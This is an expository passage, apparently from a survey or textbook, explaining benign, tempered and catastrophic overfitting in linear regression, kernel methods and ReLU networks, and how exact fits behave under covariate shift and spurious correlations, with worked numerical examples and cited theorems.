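Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. The inputs have variance 1 along each of ten strong directions, which contain all the signal, and variance 0.0001 along each of 100,000 weak directions. The weak part of a typical input then has a squared length of 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The inner product of two different inputs' weak parts is typically only about 0.03, so they are almost at right angles, and each training example in effect has a direction almost to itself.

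The ten strong coefficients end up close to their ordinary regression values, because the strong directions can fit a pattern that the examples share with the smallest increase in norm. The error left at each example is mostly label noise. The minimum-norm fit removes a leftover error e by adding e/10 times that example's own weak part to the coefficients. The weak part has squared length 10, so the prediction at that example changes by exactly e. Its inner product with a new input is only about 0.03, so the prediction there changes by about 0.003e.

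A thousand of these adjustments, with random signs, add up to about √1,000 × 0.003 ≈ 0.1 times the typical noise, which adds about 0.01σ² to the expected squared test error. Estimating ten strong coefficients from 1,000 noisy labels adds another (10/1,000)σ² = 0.01σ². The model fits all 1,000 noisy labels exactly, and its test error is about 2 percent above the Bayes error.

If there are instead only 2,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.005, the total variance is still 10, but the inner products between weak parts rise to about 0.22. The same calculation then gives an error of 0.5σ² from the absorbed noise. This is too low, because each adjustment now disturbs the fit to the other training examples and requires further corrections. The formula for equal variances, applied to the weak directions alone with γ = 2, gives σ², so the test error is roughly twice the Bayes error.

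### The theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version of this calculation. List the variances of the inputs along their principal directions from largest to smallest, as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For any k, consider only the directions after the first k, and define two effective ranks:

- r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (the largest of them)
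- R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both numbers simply count the remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both numbers are smaller. The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least b × n, where b is a constant greater than 1. It marks where the strong directions stop and the noise-absorbing ones start. The excess error from noise is then of order

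σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*).

The first term is the error from estimating the strong coefficients, and the second is the effect of the absorbed noise on new predictions. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, r₀ is only 20, the total variance of 20 divided by the largest variance of 1. Excluding the ten strong directions gives r₁₀ = 100,000, so k* = 10. R₁₀ is also 100,000, and the formula gives σ²(0.01 + 0.01).

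With 2,000 weak directions, r₁₀ is 2,000, so a split at 10 requires b to be at most 2. The formula then gives σ²(0.01 + 0.5). If b is larger, there is no split point, and the theorem guarantees that the error is at least some fixed fraction of σ². Bartlett and colleagues don't give values for their constants, so the theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the error.

They proved a lower bound of the same form as the upper bound, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the noise to be harmless. In this setting, an exact fit to noisy labels can approach the Bayes error only if the number of unimportant directions is far larger than the number of examples, which requires many more parameters than examples.

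This requirement is hard to meet if the distribution of inputs stays the same while data accumulate. Bartlett and colleagues showed that with infinitely many directions whose variances fall as 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Variances that fall as 1/k² leave too few weak directions of similar size, and variances that fall as 1/k have an infinite sum. Overfitting is benign in far more cases when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. The main variances can even fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. This extra variance must add up to a total that is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

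### What the theorem assumes, and what happens to the signal

The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input, that the noise has thin tails, and that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent, thin-tailed components. It applies to the average squared error on new inputs from the same distribution. That restriction matters because the fitted coefficients still contain the noise. The noise would affect the prediction more for an input with unusually large components in the low-variance directions, and someone could deliberately search for such inputs.

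Preserving the signal requires a separate condition. The theorem's upper limit on lost signal is small only when r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, is much smaller than n. In the example, r₀ is 20 and n is 1,000. If each of the 100,000 weak directions had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.0001, the noise would still be harmless, adding about 0.01σ² to the error. But the weak directions would then have a total variance of 10,000, and they would absorb most of the signal as well as the noise.

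The effect resembles ridge regression, a common method that adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients and so pulls them toward zero. The weak directions act like a penalty equal to their total variance. A coefficient on a strong direction with variance λ keeps a share of about

nλ / (nλ + total weak variance)

of its true value. In the first example that is 1,000/1,010, or 99 percent. In the new one it is 1,000/11,000, or 9 percent, so the model's predictions are far too close to zero.

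A common explanation for good prediction is stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the learned model. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) sketches an argument that worst-case stability can't explain benign overfitting in linear regression. Replacing one example changes the coefficients along that example's weak part. This barely affects the average error, but it can noticeably change the prediction at particular inputs, including the replaced example.

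### Ridge regression, classifiers, other norms and networks

Since weak directions already act as a penalty, adding an explicit one does not always help. Hastie and colleagues found that with equal variances, ridge regression with the best penalty always beats the exact fit, and that cross-validation, which tests the model on examples left out of the fit, finds that penalty when there is enough data. They also studied a model in which each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, so more features give more information about them. For natural settings of this model, test error kept falling as features were added past the threshold, and in very large models the best penalty was zero, so the exact fit was as good as any ridge fit. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) extends the theory to ridge fits in general, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the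 Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends it to ridge fits used as classifiers.

When a straight boundary can separate the training classes, gradient descent with the usual logistic loss converges to a different exact fit, the boundary with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest training example. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, studied two classes centered at opposite points, with a fraction η of the labels flipped. Earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues had assumed that the boundary passes through the origin. Kondo extended it by allowing an intercept, as most practical classifiers do, and proved that under certain conditions the bound on test error approaches η even though the classifier fits every flipped label.

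An intercept acts as an extra feature that equals 1 for every example, so it makes the examples overlap more and makes noise harder to absorb. If the noise in the inputs is equal in all directions, the required number of features grows at the same rate as it does without an intercept. Otherwise, it can grow faster. Even under the most favorable assumptions about the inputs, Kondo's conditions require the number of features to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that means about a billion features, up to a constant factor. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fewer features may be enough.

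The choice of optimizer can also matter. Gradient descent minimizes the Euclidean length of the coefficients, but Adam, an optimizer widely used for neural networks, in some settings minimizes the size of the largest coefficient instead. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore extends the theory to ℓp norms, a family of measures that includes Euclidean length (p = 2), the size of the largest coefficient (p = ∞) and the sum of absolute values (p = 1). The paper proves that minimizing any of these norms with p greater than 1 can give benign overfitting if the input features are independent and the noise-absorbing features are numerous and weak enough.

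How weak the weak features must be depends on the norm. Let N be the number of weak features and s² the variance of each. For Euclidean length, s²N must be much smaller than n, and n much smaller than N. The example with 100,000 weak directions meets this condition, since 10 is much smaller than 1,000 and 1,000 much smaller than 100,000. If the norm is the size of the largest coefficient, s²N² must be much smaller than n. In the example s²N² is a million, so each weak feature's variance would have to be well below a thousandth of its present value. These conditions are again sufficient but not necessary, so failing the second one doesn't prove that Adam would do badly on these data, but a guarantee for gradient descent doesn't automatically cover other optimizers.

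At p = 1 the result can fail altogether. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting for this norm when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Barzilai and Shamir found that if each feature instead takes two values, equal in size and opposite in sign, the excess error can grow in proportion to σ² log n, so that more data makes the fit worse.

The linear results apply most directly to neural networks whose hidden layers change little or not at all during training. A two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer is linear regression on that layer's outputs. Hastie and colleagues calculated the test error of such a network for one class of activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, and found the same error as for linear regression on normally distributed inputs. A network with all its layers trained is also close to linear if it is so large that training barely moves its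 parameters. Its output then changes almost in proportion to the parameter changes, and gradient descent again finds the minimum-norm fit. This approximation fails when the hidden layers change substantially during training.

### When accurate prediction requires a bad fit

In the example with the heavy tail, the exact fit kept only 9 percent of the signal. Its predictions were mostly the right answer on too small a scale, so multiplying them all by a constant would make them more accurate. But the model would then overshoot every training label. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a setting where every accurate linear predictor that a learner could reasonably find has to overshoot its training labels, even though the labels contain no noise.

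In the numerical example, inputs vary with variance 100 along one signal direction and with variance 1 along each of 50,000 nuisance directions. The label is the signal, rescaled to have variance 1. The 100 training inputs all have the same amount of signal and a label of 1. Their nuisance parts are exactly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of 50,000. A predictor that used only the signal direction would make no errors on training or new inputs. But that direction is not specified in advance, and gradient descent starting from zero can only combine the training inputs, which are mostly nuisance.

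| Predictor | Predictions at training inputs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best combination of training inputs | 5.7 | 22.2 | 0.05 |
| One pass of SGD, large steps | 2.2 to 10.9 | 23.7 | 0.07 |

The exact fit keeps 100 × 100/(100 × 100 + 50,000), or one sixth, of the signal. It reaches a global optimum of the training loss but predicts poorly on new inputs, where its predictions are too small rather than extreme. The best combination of training inputs is the exact fit multiplied by 5.7, which restores 95 percent of the signal. On new inputs, the nuisance contributions mostly cancel out. But each training input contains a nuisance vector that went into the predictor, so the scaled predictor's outputs on the training inputs are far too large.

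In general, let v be the variance of the signal direction and d the number of nuisance directions. Combinations of training inputs can predict well from about d/v² examples, but exact fits need about d/v. In this example, those thresholds are 5 and 500. With 500 examples, the exact fit has a test error of about 0.25, which the best combination reaches with about 15. Ranade and Sahai proved that between the two thresholds, any combination with a small test error must have a large training error.

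Adding a component that isn't a combination of the training inputs doesn't improve a linear method's estimate. With a single training input, for example, the data are equally consistent with the true signal direction and with its mirror image across that input. If such a component lowers the error in one of these cases, it raises the error by more in the other.

SGD can reach the good predictors in one pass if its steps are large enough. When it processes a new example, that example's nuisance part is not yet in the coefficients, so the prediction depends only on the signal learned so far. The update then moves the prediction for that example past its label by about nine times the original error. Test error falls throughout the pass while training error rises. A second pass uses the same nuisance vectors, and both errors get worse. With steps twenty times smaller, repeated passes steadily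 reduce the training error, but the test error barely improves on always predicting zero.

The setting is artificial, since real training inputs don't all contain the same amount of signal or have perfectly perpendicular nuisance parts. Ranade and Sahai report that the main results also hold in a companion study with random training inputs. They also show that a nonlinear way of combining the examples can avoid the large training error.

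The good predictors are also sensitive to small, deliberate changes in the input. Ranade and Sahai consider changes that leave the signal, and therefore the correct label, untouched. Suppose the nuisance features are altered by an average of 0.01 each, one percent of their normal variation. A random change of that size moves the best predictor's output by about 0.002, but a change aligned with the nuisance vectors stored in the coefficients moves it by 0.48, almost half the label's standard deviation. The same attack moves the exact fit's output by only 0.08, because its coefficients are smaller. A predictor that recovers the full signal would need at least 2,500 examples to keep the largest change in its output below 0.1, five times as many as the exact fit needs to start predicting well.

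## Low-dimensional data: when fitting noise raises error

In linear regression, noise does little harm when the inputs have far more weak directions than there are training examples. Many data sets don't have that many directions. For example, a curve fitted to temperature readings over time has only one input, however many readings are taken. When the number of dimensions stays fixed as data accumulate, most standard methods that fit noisy labels exactly never reach the Bayes error, even on new examples from the same distribution.

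### The nearest-neighbor rule

The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Each training example is its own nearest neighbor, so the rule fits every training label exactly. Suppose there are two classes and random mistakes flip 10 percent of the labels. With plenty of data, a new input's nearest neighbor almost always has the same true class, so the prediction is wrong only when the neighbor's label was flipped, which happens 10 percent of the time.

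If the test labels contain the same noise, the prediction and the test label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, whereas the best possible predictor has an error of 10 percent. For a noise rate p, the limiting error is 2p(1 − p) on noisy test labels and p on correct ones, a classic result that Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) recall in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*.

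More data bring the nearest neighbor closer but don't make its label more reliable. A majority vote among several neighbors reduces the effect of wrong labels. With three neighbors, the prediction is wrong only if at least two of their labels are wrong, which lowers the error measured against correct labels from 10 to 2.8 percent. If the number of neighbors grows slowly with the data, the error approaches the Bayes error, but the voting rule no longer fits every training label.

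### Deep networks in the three-way taxonomy

The nearest-neighbor rule is a standard case of tempered overfitting, a category that Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They classify a method by the limit of its expected test error as the training set grows, with the distribution fixed. Some methods in the table don't fit their data exactly.

| Type | Limit in regression (squared error) | Limit in classification with K equally common classes | Examples |
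|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes error | Bayes error | networks stopped early, voting among a growing number of neighbors |
| Tempered | above the Bayes error but finite | between the Bayes error and guessing | nearest neighbor, straight lines between data points |
| Catastrophic | infinite | guessing, 1 − 1/K | a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

To classify the overfitting of deep networks, Mallinar and colleagues plotted test error against the share of wrong training labels for increasingly large training sets. They call such a plot a noise profile. In one experiment, they trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fit every training label. As the training set grew, the profile settled on a curve well above the Bayes error, so the network's overfitting was tempered. They found the same with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with photographs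 of the house numbers 0 and 1, and with simpler networks on handwritten digits.

The classification profiles all seemed to approach straight lines with a slope of one, so each additional percentage point of wrong training labels added about one point of test error. This is the same rate as for the nearest-neighbor rule on correct test labels. The profile was tempered even on a task where the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the true label was always the same. A three-layer network that fit the wrong labels did not learn to predict the true label everywhere.

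The same kind of network was nearly benign when training stopped at the best time. On the house numbers, the error of early-stopped networks approached zero with more data, even when many labels were wrong. In a regression task with a constant target, a network's test error came close to the Bayes error early in training. It rose once the training error fell below the noise variance, which could happen only if the network fit noise.

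In these experiments, fitting wrong labels caused a lasting increase in error, but the increase was roughly proportional to the number of wrong labels. The data sets were of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether deep networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

### How much space a wrong label affects

The training inputs divide the input space into cells, each containing the points closest to one training input. With n examples, a cell contains on average 1/n of the space. Suppose a model fits each wrong label with a bump half as wide as its cell in every direction. The bump fills half the cell in one dimension, a quarter in two, and about a thousandth in ten. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the bumps cover 5 percent of the space in one dimension, 2.5 percent in two, and 0.01 percent in ten.

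Collecting more data does not change these percentages. Ten times as many examples include ten times as many wrong labels, but each wrong label causes errors in a region one tenth the size.

High dimension doesn't help every method. The nearest-neighbor rule predicts the wrong label throughout the cell around a mislabeled point, so its error is the same in any number of dimensions. Even in low dimension, a function can fit a wrong label without being wrong over a fixed share of the cell, by jumping to that label and back in an extremely narrow spike. Most standard methods avoid such spikes because they favor smooth functions.

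### Kernel methods in a fixed number of dimensions

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of bumps, one centered on each training input. A function called the kernel sets their shape. With the Laplace kernel, each bump has a sharp peak and decays exponentially with distance. The exact fit is again a minimum-norm interpolator, and here the norm measures roughness.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that no choice of bump width makes this exact fit benign when the number of dimensions is fixed and odd. They assume a smooth target function that isn't zero everywhere, inputs spread over a ball with no empty or extremely dense regions, and noise that adds or subtracts 1 at random. With high probability, the excess squared error then stays above a positive constant, even if someone chooses the width after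 seeing the data.

The proof covers two ranges of bump width. If the bumps are about as wide as the distance between neighboring points, or wider, the curve can't change quickly enough to keep the error from each noisy label close to that point. If they are much narrower, the curve falls back toward zero between the points and no longer follows the target function, as happened with the unscaled high-degree polynomials. The two ranges overlap, so every width causes at least one of these problems.

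Later work removed the restriction to odd dimensions and the Laplace kernel. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to every fixed dimension, for kernels within a certain range of smoothness. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers a broader class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, again with any bump width.

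A model need not fit its data exactly to suffer this harm. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, consider any function whose training error is below the noise variance by a fixed proportion and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the smoothest exact fit. For kernels in Buchholz's range, they proved that its excess error stays above a constant. They also proved that very wide ReLU networks overfit harmfully in a fixed dimension if training barely moves their parameters, because such networks behave like kernel regression. (A ReLU is an activation function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.)

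Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) drop the kernel altogether in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order k, using averages of p-th powers. The theorem covers every exact fit whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, whatever method produced it. It assumes that:

- the inputs fill a bounded region of d dimensions, with a density that is nowhere close to zero or extremely high;
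- the labels are noisy everywhere, but very large labels are rare;
- the ideal predictor is itself smooth;
- k is between d/p and 1.5d/p.

With enough data, the excess error is then very likely to be at least C/γ^(pd/(kp − d)), where C does not depend on the number of examples.

The proof first builds an exact fit from separate bumps, one for each training point. The norm of this fit is an upper bound on the minimum norm. The proof then shows that a fixed share of the training points have noisy labels and are not unusually close to other points. A function within the norm bound can't be steep around most of these points, so it stays wrong over a ball of volume about 1/n around each of them. The number of balls is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

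In three dimensions with p = 2 and k = 2, the smoothness corresponding to the Laplace kernel, the exponent on γ is 6. Doubling the permitted norm therefore cuts the guaranteed error by a factor of 64. The theorem gives a strong bound for fits that are about as smooth as possible, but a weak one for much rougher fits.

These theorems show that some harm remains, but not how much. Mallinar and colleagues estimated the amount for kernel regression from the kernel's eigenvalues, which play the role of the input variances in linear regression. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i^α with α greater than 1, the test error tends to α times the noise variance σ². For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d, or 10 percent of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel is smoother, and its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i. Fitting the data exactly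 with it is catastrophic.

The estimate approximates the kernel's features as random and normally distributed. In one dimension, it gives an excess error of σ², but the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighboring points, and calculating their excess error directly gives 2σ²/3. The estimate therefore shows how error falls with dimension better than it predicts the exact size of the error.

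### Shallow ReLU networks

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width with a single input. Of all the networks that fit the data exactly, the learning rule picks the one with the smallest weights. Its output is made of straight segments that don't always connect neighboring data points directly, because each bend adds to the size of the weights.

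Suppose neighboring training inputs at 0, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.12 have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, and all the points farther out have label 0. Connecting the points with straight lines would give a flat top at height 1, with a bend at each end. The minimum-norm network instead extends the steep lines through the left and right pairs upward until they meet in a single bend at height 6. If the points in each pair were 0.001 apart and the gap between the pairs stayed the same, the spike would reach 51.

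Randomly placed inputs produce such close pairs by chance. The height of a spike depends on the larger of the two small gaps. Halving both gaps makes the arrangement about a quarter as common but the spike twice as high. The squared error is then four times as large, which offsets the lower frequency. Spikes of every height therefore add about equally to the average squared error, which is infinite. Absolute error only doubles, so taller spikes add less and less to its average.

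Joshi and colleagues proved that the same network's overfitting is therefore catastrophic in squared error but tempered in absolute error. The absolute error is finite for a typical large training set, but its average over all possible training sets, which Mallinar and colleagues use in their definition, is infinite because a few sets have enormous errors. If the inputs are evenly spaced, spikes can at most double the curve's height, and the overfitting is tempered by both measures.

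The height of a spike matters less in classification, where only the sign of the output counts. Kornowski and colleagues found tempered overfitting in two-layer ReLU classifiers with one input variable, on a task where the correct label is always +1 and noise flips a share p of the training labels. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends toward networks that satisfy certain conditions for maximizing the margin. Given enough data, any such network that fits the training set has an error rate, measured against the correct labels, between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. If training also reaches a local optimum of the margin-maximization problem, the error rate is proportional to p.

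For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they proved that overfitting is benign if the noise rate is low enough, the margin is close to the largest possible, and the number of dimensions exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples. For 500 examples, that means at least 250,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The inputs are then almost at right angles to one another. The network can use its biases (constants added inside each neuron) to predict +1 nearly everywhere, and its other weights to fit the examples with negative labels. Without biases, a two-neuron network that fits even one negative label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

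In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension increased, starting at far lower dimensions than the theorem requires. But when nearly half of the labels were wrong, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Increasing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made almost no difference, so a larger network can't replace higher-dimensional data in this setting.

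### Fitting noise with narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues argue that smoothness matters more than dimension. They constructed a kernel that overfits benignly in any fixed dimension by adding a very narrow bump of height ρ to an ordinary smooth kernel. The narrow bumps around different training inputs barely overlap, so they affect the fit in almost the same way as a ridge penalty of size ρ. Between the training inputs, the prediction is close to that of ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At each training input, a spike makes up the difference between that prediction and the noisy label.

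If ρ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow quickly enough as the dataset grows, the test error approaches the Bayes error. With a suitable ρ, it falls as fast as the best ridge fit's error, up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting the noise does little harm in this construction, though it does not help either.

The fitted function must be extremely steep in places, because the theorem requires spikes narrower than about n^(−2/d), roughly the distance between the two closest of n training points in d dimensions. For 1,000 points on an interval of length 1, that distance is about a millionth, while the average spacing is a thousandth. Fitting a label that is wrong by 1 then takes a slope of about a million, and ten times as much data makes the slope 100 times steeper. The requirement is milder in ten dimensions, where the spikes for 1,000 points are about 0.25 wide and the typical spacing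 is 0.5. A logarithmic factor in the theorem makes the spikes narrower still.

The spikes are still errors, which could matter to someone who searches for them, but random new inputs rarely land on them. The construction does not contradict the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues, because the constructed function's norm grows far beyond that of the smoothest exact fit.

Haas and colleagues also built a neural network that behaves this way, by adding a small, fast wave to the ReLU (amplitude about 0.014, frequency 100). They trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points around a circle. An ordinary ReLU network fit the points too smoothly and predicted badly, while the modified network fit them with sharp spikes and came close to the best possible test error. When they removed the wave after training and kept the learned weights, the spikes disappeared and the smooth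 part of the prediction remained.

This shows that such networks can exist and gradient descent can find them, at least on a tiny data set. Standard networks don't have this built-in wave. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well, and Haas and colleagues don't yet know how to design suitable activation functions for more complex networks or data.

### Whether images and text are low-dimensional

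Many theorems on benign overfitting require more dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because its training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. The theorem for ReLU classifiers would require about 2.5 billion dimensions for a training set of this size. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of photographs.

The number of pixels may also overstate the dimension that matters. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, and most combinations of pixel values don't look like a photograph. If images lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension is the relevant one in Mallinar and colleagues' kernel calculation. They say that researchers still need to separate its effect on overfitting from the effect of the number of input values.

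The fixed-dimension theorems are also hard to apply to images. An image format has a fixed number of pixels, so if the theorems' other assumptions hold, error should eventually stop falling as data accumulate. But the guaranteed error could be negligible in thousands of dimensions, and Haas and colleagues note that their methods don't readily show how it depends on dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues assume that the inputs fill a region of the space, which images would not do if they lie on a thin surface within it. They describe the range between fixed and very high dimension as an open problem.

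For images, the noise profiles are better evidence than any of these theorems. Networks that fit wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset showed tempered overfitting, as expected for low-dimensional data, but this doesn't prove that low dimension was the cause.

Text is even further from the theorems' assumptions. A passage is a sequence of symbols from a finite list, so passages don't form a continuous space where adding data would bring training examples arbitrarily close to a new one. Language models convert the symbols into vectors with many coordinates, but the number of coordinates doesn't show how many independent ways the passages vary, or how much a wrong label on one passage affects predictions for others.

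## Data that differ from the training data

Covariate shift is a kind of distribution shift in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs may receive blurred ones. An exact fit that is benign on the old distribution can be harmful on the new one, because mistakes on inputs that were rare before the shift barely affect average test error on the old distribution.

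### Where the fit stores the noise

In the linear example with 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the minimum-norm fit stored the label noise in its coefficients on the weak directions. This did little harm because new inputs had a variance of only 0.0001 along each weak direction.

Suppose that after a shift, the variance along each weak direction is 0.01. A weak feature then has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of a strong feature's. But the inner product between the weak parts of a new input and a training example rises from about 0.03 to about 0.3. A leftover error of e at one training example now changes the new prediction by about 0.03e, and a thousand such changes with random signs add up to roughly the size of the noise. The excess error rises from 0.02σ² to about 1.01σ², although the coefficients and the correct answer for every input are unchanged.

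Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, proved a general version. Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of the inputs by α along each of the k strong directions and by β along each weak one. The excess error from noise is then of order

σ²(α × k/n + β × n/R_k),

where R_k is the effective number of weak directions. Without a shift, α and β are both 1, and the formula is the one that Bartlett and colleagues found. In the example, both fractions are 0.01 and β is 100.

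Some shifts lower the error, but the same shift can raise it when there are more weak directions. Suppose the new inputs have twice the variance along the strong directions and a tenth of the variance along the weak ones. With 20,000 weak directions and the same total weak variance in training, most of the error comes from stored noise, so the shift cuts the excess error from 0.06σ² to 0.025σ². With a million weak directions, stored noise contributes little error even before the shift. The shift then mainly increases the error caused by mistakes in the strong coefficients, and the excess error rises from 0.011σ² to 0.020σ². Mallinar and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations with 60 examples and ten strong directions.

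Having more weak directions also makes the fit less sensitive to shifts along them. With a million weak directions, the hundredfold increase in their variance would add only about 0.1σ². Having more of them does not protect against larger variation along the strong directions.

The formula assumes that old and new inputs vary along the same principal directions. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. They found that for overfitting to be benign, the training inputs need many weak directions of similar size, but the new inputs don't. For the new inputs, the total variance outside the strong directions matters. If all the new inputs' weak variance in the example, 10 in total, moved into a single direction chosen without regard to the training data, the stored noise would still add about 0.01σ² on average.

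Tang and colleagues also give an example of a harmful shift, though for ridge regression rather than an exact fit. The training inputs vary slightly along weak directions whose number is proportional to √n, while the new inputs vary as much along these as along the strong ones. Whatever the ridge penalty, the excess error can't fall faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which uses only the directions of largest variance, achieves a rate of 1/n if the signal lies in those directions. It puts no weight on the other directions, so it can't use them to fit noise, and it therefore generally can't fit noisy labels exactly.

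Mallinar and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 photographs, using linear models that fit the training set exactly. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and made the models more accurate than on the original images. Adding random noise to the pixels increased the variance along weak directions and made the models less accurate. Small neural networks trained on artificial data behaved like the linear models, but only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions, both kinds of shift raised the error, though the kind expected to be harmful raised it more. A ResNet trained to fit CIFAR-10 exactly behaved the same way. Widening the small networks made no difference, so adding parameters to a network doesn't help it tolerate these shifts in the way that extra weak directions help a linear model.

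### Larger models and small groups

A model can also fail on new data even when all its training labels are correct. It may rely on a spurious feature, which accompanies the label in most of the training data but doesn't determine it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with two photo datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the models had to tell blond hair from other colors, and few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, they had to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the birds appeared against a matching background of water or land.

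Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups, such as blond men and blond women, and recorded each model's error on the group it classified worst. To help the small groups, they weighted the training loss so that each group counted equally. For CelebA, they trained ResNets of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they took features from an already trained network, combined them into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a linear classifier.

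| Data | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | wide networks, exact fit | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | many random features, exact fit | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and water birds on land. These groups were in the training data, and the test images came from the same source. Their high error would become typical if the model were used mainly on images from such a group.

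Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorize. In one of their simulations, 90 percent of 3,000 training examples belonged to groups in which the spurious features matched the label. Each example also had 100 core features, which depended on the label itself but were very noisy. Averaging the core features gives the right label about 84 percent of the time, so a model that relied on them would have to memorize roughly 480 exceptions. The spurious features were much less noisy, and a model that relied on them would have to memorize only the 300 examples in the minority groups. Memorizing an example requires extra weight on features that single it out, so a minimum-norm fit tends to rely on the spurious features, which leave fewer exceptions.

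In this simulation, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5 percent, from a model too small to fit the data, while very large models leveled off at about 55 percent. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious features with pure noise, the large models did best. They also proved that the effect can occur in a linear model, though their proof assumes an extreme imbalance, with at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples in the majority groups. Under that imbalance, worst-group error is at least two thirds when the model has enough noise features to memorize the exceptions, but it can be below one quarter when the model has none.

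### Why reweighting the loss does little after an exact fit

When Sagawa and colleagues trained models without giving the small groups extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Adding that weight helped small models but not large ones.

With squared loss, a model that fits every example exactly has zero loss however the examples are weighted. In a linear model, the weights change only the size of each example's contribution to a gradient step, so gradient descent from zero still ends at the minimum-norm interpolator.

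The logistic loss used for classifiers never reaches zero, but the outcome is the same. If a linear model classifies an example correctly with a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Giving the example a weight of 100 therefore changes its loss about as much as reducing its margin by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. As training continues, the coefficients and all the margins grow without limit, so this fixed difference matters less and less. The boundary approaches the one with the largest margin whether or not the loss is weighted.

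A model too small to fit every example has to trade errors on one group against errors on another, so the weight given to each group's errors in training matters. Stronger regularization also lowered the worst-group error of large models, but raised their average error somewhat.

Sagawa and colleagues got better results by removing images at random until all four groups were as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 percent for the best small network trained on all the data. With balanced groups, larger models did better on both measures. So the large networks' failure on small groups depended on the mix of training data, not on exact fitting alone.

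*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) examines training without weights. To measure how much a model relies on the background in a photograph of a boat, for example, it pairs that background with an unrelated object and checks how much the output still varies with the original label. The paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss, which implies that a spurious feature can improve predictions when new data resemble the training data. Low test error is therefore poor evidence that a model has avoided spurious features.

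### Far from the training data

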